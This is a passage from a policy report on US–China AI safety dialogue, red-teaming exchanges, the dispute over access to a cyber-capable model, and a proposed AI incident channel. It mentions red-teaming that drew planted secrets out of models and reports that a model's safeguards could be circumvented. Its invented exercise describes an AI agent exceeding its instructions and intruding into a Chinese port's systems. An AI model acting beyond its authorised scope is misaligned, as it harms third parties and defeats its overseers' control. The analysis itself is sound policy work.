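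Singapore's government held a broader red-teaming challenge in late 2024. Testers from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four open and closed models, and they drew out more biased answers in their own languages than in English. China appears to have been among the nine. If so, this event came the closest of any of these to joint US–China testing, since some of the models were American. The Chinese testers contributed knowledge of their own culture and did not act for their government. Cultural bias also has little to do with weapons, and it is the kind of subject Bucknall and colleagues suggest rivals start with.

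Access to a closed model reveals the most, though how much depends on the terms of access. At the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let the public attack their models in an event backed by the White House. More than two thousand people took short turns at computers the organisers supplied. Some got models to produce false statements or reveal secrets the organisers had planted. The companies have long since replaced those models, so the event matters now mainly because it showed that competitors would accept public testing under common rules, at least when testers got no more access than a customer would.

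Governments have gone further with allies they already share secrets with. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024, which required OpenAI to trust both institutes with an unreleased product.

The best example of competitors testing each other's models came in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that some of OpenAI's general-purpose models were too willing to help with simulated misuse. Both companies published results that reflected badly on their own models as well as the other's. But they work in the same country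 under the same laws, and neither had to fear that the other would use its findings in a war.

No Chinese company or government body provided a model for the DEF CON event or took part in the network's pilot or the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. Bucknall and colleagues show that China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, but governments and companies have not turned this scientific contact into shared tests of advanced models.

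Even with full access to the model provided for testing, a tester could examine it thoroughly and still not know whether the other side's military uses that model, an altered copy of it, or something else.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

A case from 2026 shows what can happen when somebody from a rival state asks for the most revealing option. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could strengthen their systems. The programme later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese.

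At a closed-door Track II meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to an AI model. The company refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report, adds that officials at the White House National Security Council were alarmed. US officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. If they were right, the request was an official message delivered at an unofficial meeting, and it meant something different than it would have from a curious academic.

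Each side has a defensible reason for its position. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reports that Chinese officials feared someone could turn the model into an offensive cyber weapon. Testing it would have helped them judge the danger and find weak points in China's own systems. But a tester who can use Mythos to find flaws in Chinese systems can use it to find flaws in American ones, so in this case testing for safety also gives away the capability.

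The US government soon restricted access far more widely. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions on cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic withdrew both models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Taken literally, the order would have barred British government testers as well as Chinese ones.

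Accounts of the motive for the curbs differ, though they could all be true. Anthropic believed the government acted after learning that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine aurait accédé au modèle IA* (2026), citing the news outlet Semafor, reports that officials also feared a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, later described the curbs as a way to keep infrastructure safe, in an interview reported in Seth's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

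The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). By mid-July it had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour cooperation with China, concluded that Chinese access to the latest American models should not be on the agenda for official talks.

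Beijing's public position then hardened. At the end of August, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, often used to signal official thinking, accused Anthropic of bad behaviour. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account also said that before serious talks, Washington would have to show that American AI companies face the same requirements on safety, disclosure and audits. A few weeks later the two governments agreed on the AI incident channel, which carries messages but gives neither side a model to test.

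The demand for audits does at least suggest an option short of access. American testers could run an agreed test on Mythos and give their Chinese counterparts a limited result, and Chinese testers could do the same with a model of their own. Beijing would learn how dangerous Mythos is without getting to use it. But the result would not help Chinese engineers find flaws in their own networks. They would depend on software makers to fix the flaws Mythos finds and send the fixes to Chinese customers too. Until the fixes arrived, Glasswing's members could know of weaknesses that China did not.

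## How exercises reach governments, and where US–China talks stand

Whatever the players in the pilot-death game learned could affect a real crisis only if it reached people in office.

### From an unofficial meeting to an official position

Exercises usually reach governments through former officials. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who both worked in the US government and now take part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, describe the process in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Serving officials seldom have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of one problem. Outsiders can do that work, look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap, and brief serving officials. The government may then adopt some of the ideas or none. Edelman stresses that governments keep "total deniability" throughout. He compares the process to a UN cybersecurity group he was involved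 in, where experts worked out common understandings and governments later decided whether to accept them.

Deniability lets a government consider an idea without publicly endorsing it, but it also makes influence hard to trace, because a government that adopts an idea need not credit the people who proposed it. The other side also doesn't always believe the denial. American officials assumed that Beijing was behind the Chinese think tank's request to Anthropic in Singapore.

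The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is the best place to look for influence on governments because it has run since 2019. Good evidence would be an official saying where an idea came from, or an official text that repeats wording from an unofficial one. Little such evidence is public. Edelman claims only that such talks "hopefully" give governments better ideas than they would otherwise have, and he and Hass are describing their own project.

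The dialogue's glossary of AI terms offers a small test of whether its work reaches governments, since wording is easy to follow. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use Trump's new term, but the Chinese text quoted by ChinaTechNews calls it an AI dialogue. The glossary may well help experts understand each other, but it evidently did not settle what the two governments call the subject.

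The nuclear statement of November 2024 looks more like a success. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, five years after the Brookings–Tsinghua talks on AI and security began. But that timing doesn't show that the talks led to the statement. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the official talks held in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander think each government favoured the restraint for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only when and where to announce it. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human involved in such decisions.

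Unofficial talks could still have helped, perhaps by showing each side that the other would agree if asked. That would need confirmation from someone who prepared the statement. None of these accounts connects the statement with a tabletop exercise.

### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

The first official US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted towards politics and trade. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

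Delegations like these would also spoil an exercise. One team could explain what an AI system had done but might lack the authority to respond, and the other would have the opposite problem.

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists, and expected talks within four to eight weeks. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the agenda. The first session took place in September, as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to a commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer met for eight hours at the JPMorgan Chase headquarters in New York, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary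 on the Chinese business site Huxiu. All three can reach their presidents quickly, but they do not usually handle malfunctioning weapons or computer intrusions.

On 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced the dialogue and the AI incident channel. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). So there may soon be two channels for an accident involving a military AI system, and nobody has explained publicly which one to use.

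Huxiu connects the channel with a near miss that CNN reported on 18 September. That spring, during the conflict with Iran, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The resulting report wrongly described the ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

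The episode is a very good argument for an incident channel, but Huxiu's only evidence that it led to this one is that it happened first. Neither government has linked the two. In May, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, had asked for a communication mechanism for AI incidents, and the OpenAI and Berkeley workshop had listed hotlines in 2023. Any of these may have helped bring about the channel.

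The governments planned another exchange for November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention exercises.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump told NBC that they wanted "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent went further the next day, describing an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This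 would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports Xi's calls for coordination on AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention military operations, the incident channel or exercises.

It is unclear whether officials also held the separate November session. Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the leaders met, still described the next dialogue as set for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

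### What people want from the dialogue

MacCarthy and Schonander propose the most modest plan. Specialists from government agencies would meet regularly to exchange test methods, with no binding commitments. The meetings would not cover export controls. Each side might promise to contact the other between meetings if something urgent happened. Red lines could come later, once the exchanges had restored some trust.

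The word "parallel" comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Under his approach, each country acts because it thinks a measure is sensible, so neither has to wait for a concession from the other. A parallel exercise would fit this approach well.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a crisis-management mechanism in which the two governments would define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious for now. But this version of the dialogue most needs a tabletop exercise, because a red line that seems clear when negotiated may be hard to apply to an ambiguous incident.

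Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. He also favours tighter export controls, which he thinks are compatible with cooperation on safety. An exercise could do little to advance the agreements he wants, because limits on development would require a way to check compliance, and playing out a crisis doesn't provide one.

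The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed a standing dialogue on AI incidents. Experts could use it to go through minor cases before a serious one happens, much as the American and Soviet navies did under their 1972 agreement. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, similarly argues that without incident reports there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks are changing. Abiri would next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

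Among Chinese scholars, Xiao's proposals come closest to the subject of this report. In May 2026 she called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and listed narrower steps, including joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI risks, technical exchanges on safety evaluation, and talks on terminology. She also warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Xiao and Edelman presented the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue's work in Geneva, so at least one senior Chinese participant in that dialogue openly wants exercises. The newsletter aisafetychina, which summarises her proposals, cautions that such views do not reflect official policy.

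Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao proposes building on the nuclear statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and working out detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risks. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reporting and red teaming if they are reciprocal, but says China would not accept a framework that the United States had defined alone. Her condition would presumably apply to exercises too, so a scenario written entirely by the United States would be a poor starting point.

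### Spying, empty talk and unanswered calls

Critics reasonably worry that rivals could use joint exercises to gather intelligence. A rival who watches officials handle a fictional incident learns whom they call, how long they take and where they get stuck. The American who described the pilot-death game was not worried about this because he wanted his message to reach Beijing. His reasoning applies better to academics than to serving officials, who know more secrets.

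A rehearsal of the incident channel can lower the risk of revealing sensitive information if the governments share only what the channel needs to work, such as a contact point, a message format and a deadline for replies. Each team can discuss everything else in a separate room. Some risk remains, since a slow reply on a Saturday would be useful information for anyone planning an attack.

Others doubt that talks achieve anything. They can point to the two years of silence after Geneva, and to 14 unofficial rounds that have led to no publicly known official exercise. Hass answers that progress is "jagged", with sudden advances following meetings that seem unproductive. He may be right, but the claim is hard to test because any unproductive year might precede an advance. A fairer test would be whether a meeting produces something officials can use, even if only an agreed message form.

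The balloon crisis is a harder case for exercises. China turned down Austin's call soon after an American fighter destroyed the balloon, and its defence ministry later said that shooting it down had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. Beijing refused the call by choice, not because the telephone line failed, and practice cannot prevent such a refusal.

Practice might still make silence less likely in some cases. Austin's request came from a cabinet member after the United States had used force, so accepting it would have had political meaning. A duty officer who confirms receipt of a technical warning concedes much less. The two governments could agree that acknowledging a warning implies no admission of fault, and rehearse these acknowledgements until they become routine. In a crisis as public as the one over the balloon, leaders might forbid officers to acknowledge a warning at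 all.

### Rehearsing the AI incident channel: an illustration

In this invented exercise, an American company's AI agent is looking for weaknesses in a shipping firm's network when it goes beyond its instructions and enters the systems of a Chinese port. It is 8 p.m. on Friday in Washington and 9 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing.

| Hours elapsed | The American team learns | The Chinese team learns | What they must decide |
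|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Cranes have stopped, and the intruder is using American servers | Whether Beijing should call before it knows if this is an attack |
| 2 | The company reports that it has lost control of an agent | A second port has the same problem | Whether an unconfirmed report is enough for an American alert |
| 4 | The company has stopped the agent but cannot say what it changed | An American alert arrives, blaming a malfunction | What proof Beijing needs, and what it holds back from doing meanwhile |
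| 24 | Beijing asks for the agent's full records | The cranes work again, but engineers find unfamiliar code | Who declares the incident over |

An immediate problem is that the public statements do not identify who would staff the channel, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. Bessent led the talks on it, but a Treasury official on night duty would need to find someone who can read network records. A cybersecurity agency would have that person but could not promise that the military would hold back. According to Huxiu, Beijing has not clearly named an office to take on the line either. If the Chinese navy meanwhile asks about the ports over the military line, the Americans would also have to give the same answer on both lines.

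Governments also have to decide when an incident warrants an alert. Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. At hour two, the American team does not know whether the incident is serious, or even whether the company's agent caused it. Beijing may decide it is under attack while the team waits to be certain, but recipients will stop paying attention to alerts if governments report every suspicion. Huxiu also describes a dispute over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, which China does not want to leave to Washington alone.

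The organisers could then run the scenario again with criminals in a third country using an openly released Chinese model. China might reasonably say it no longer controls the model. The United States might answer that the model is still Chinese and that Beijing owed Washington a warning. The cargo ship is also awkward, because an American alert about it would have meant admitting to a boarding that never happened.

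After the alert, the Chinese team faces the problem from the pilot-death game, because an attacker would also claim a malfunction. The agent's full records would help prove the claim, but they might expose the company's methods and the weaknesses the agent had found. The Americans could share less, such as the addresses the agent used and the exact time the company stopped it, and Chinese engineers could compare these with their own records. A match would show that the Americans had told the truth about those details, though it would not prove that the intrusion was accidental.

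According to Yuyuan Tantian, the rules should cover which incidents governments report, how quickly, what information they share and the consequences for failing to report. The first three suit a rehearsal, and the teams could leave with a draft form and deadlines to test next time. Governments would have to negotiate the consequences, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid a negotiation.

### Who could host

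The official dialogue is the natural place for this rehearsal because the two governments will have to run the channel themselves. But the dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could delay the exercise, and each side would have to bring in technical and military staff who do not normally attend. The Brookings–Tsinghua group could try the scenario first. It has kept meeting through several bad periods in US–China relations, and a failed game there would not embarrass serving officials, but its members could only guess at how a duty officer would behave.

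The UN could offer a neutral venue. Hass and Edelman recorded their conversation at a conference on AI and security organised by UNIDIR, which had also put Edelman and Xiao on stage together. A UN host would suit those in China who want more countries involved, such as Cai and Yuyuan Tantian, but it would be harder to win support for one in Washington. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An exercise is not regulation, but his officials might not want to have to argue that.

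A UN exercise with many countries could be useful for practising general matters, such as how a small state with few experts reports an AI incident. The United States and China are unlikely to reveal their actual procedures in front of other countries. UNIDIR might instead host an exercise for the two delegations, provide a neutral team to run it, and let the delegations keep the results.

Edelman points out a less obvious difficulty with the UN, which generally uses "intergovernmental" to mean that companies and civil society are not invited. In the port scenario only the company could stop the agent, so the organisers would need to find a way to include the company.
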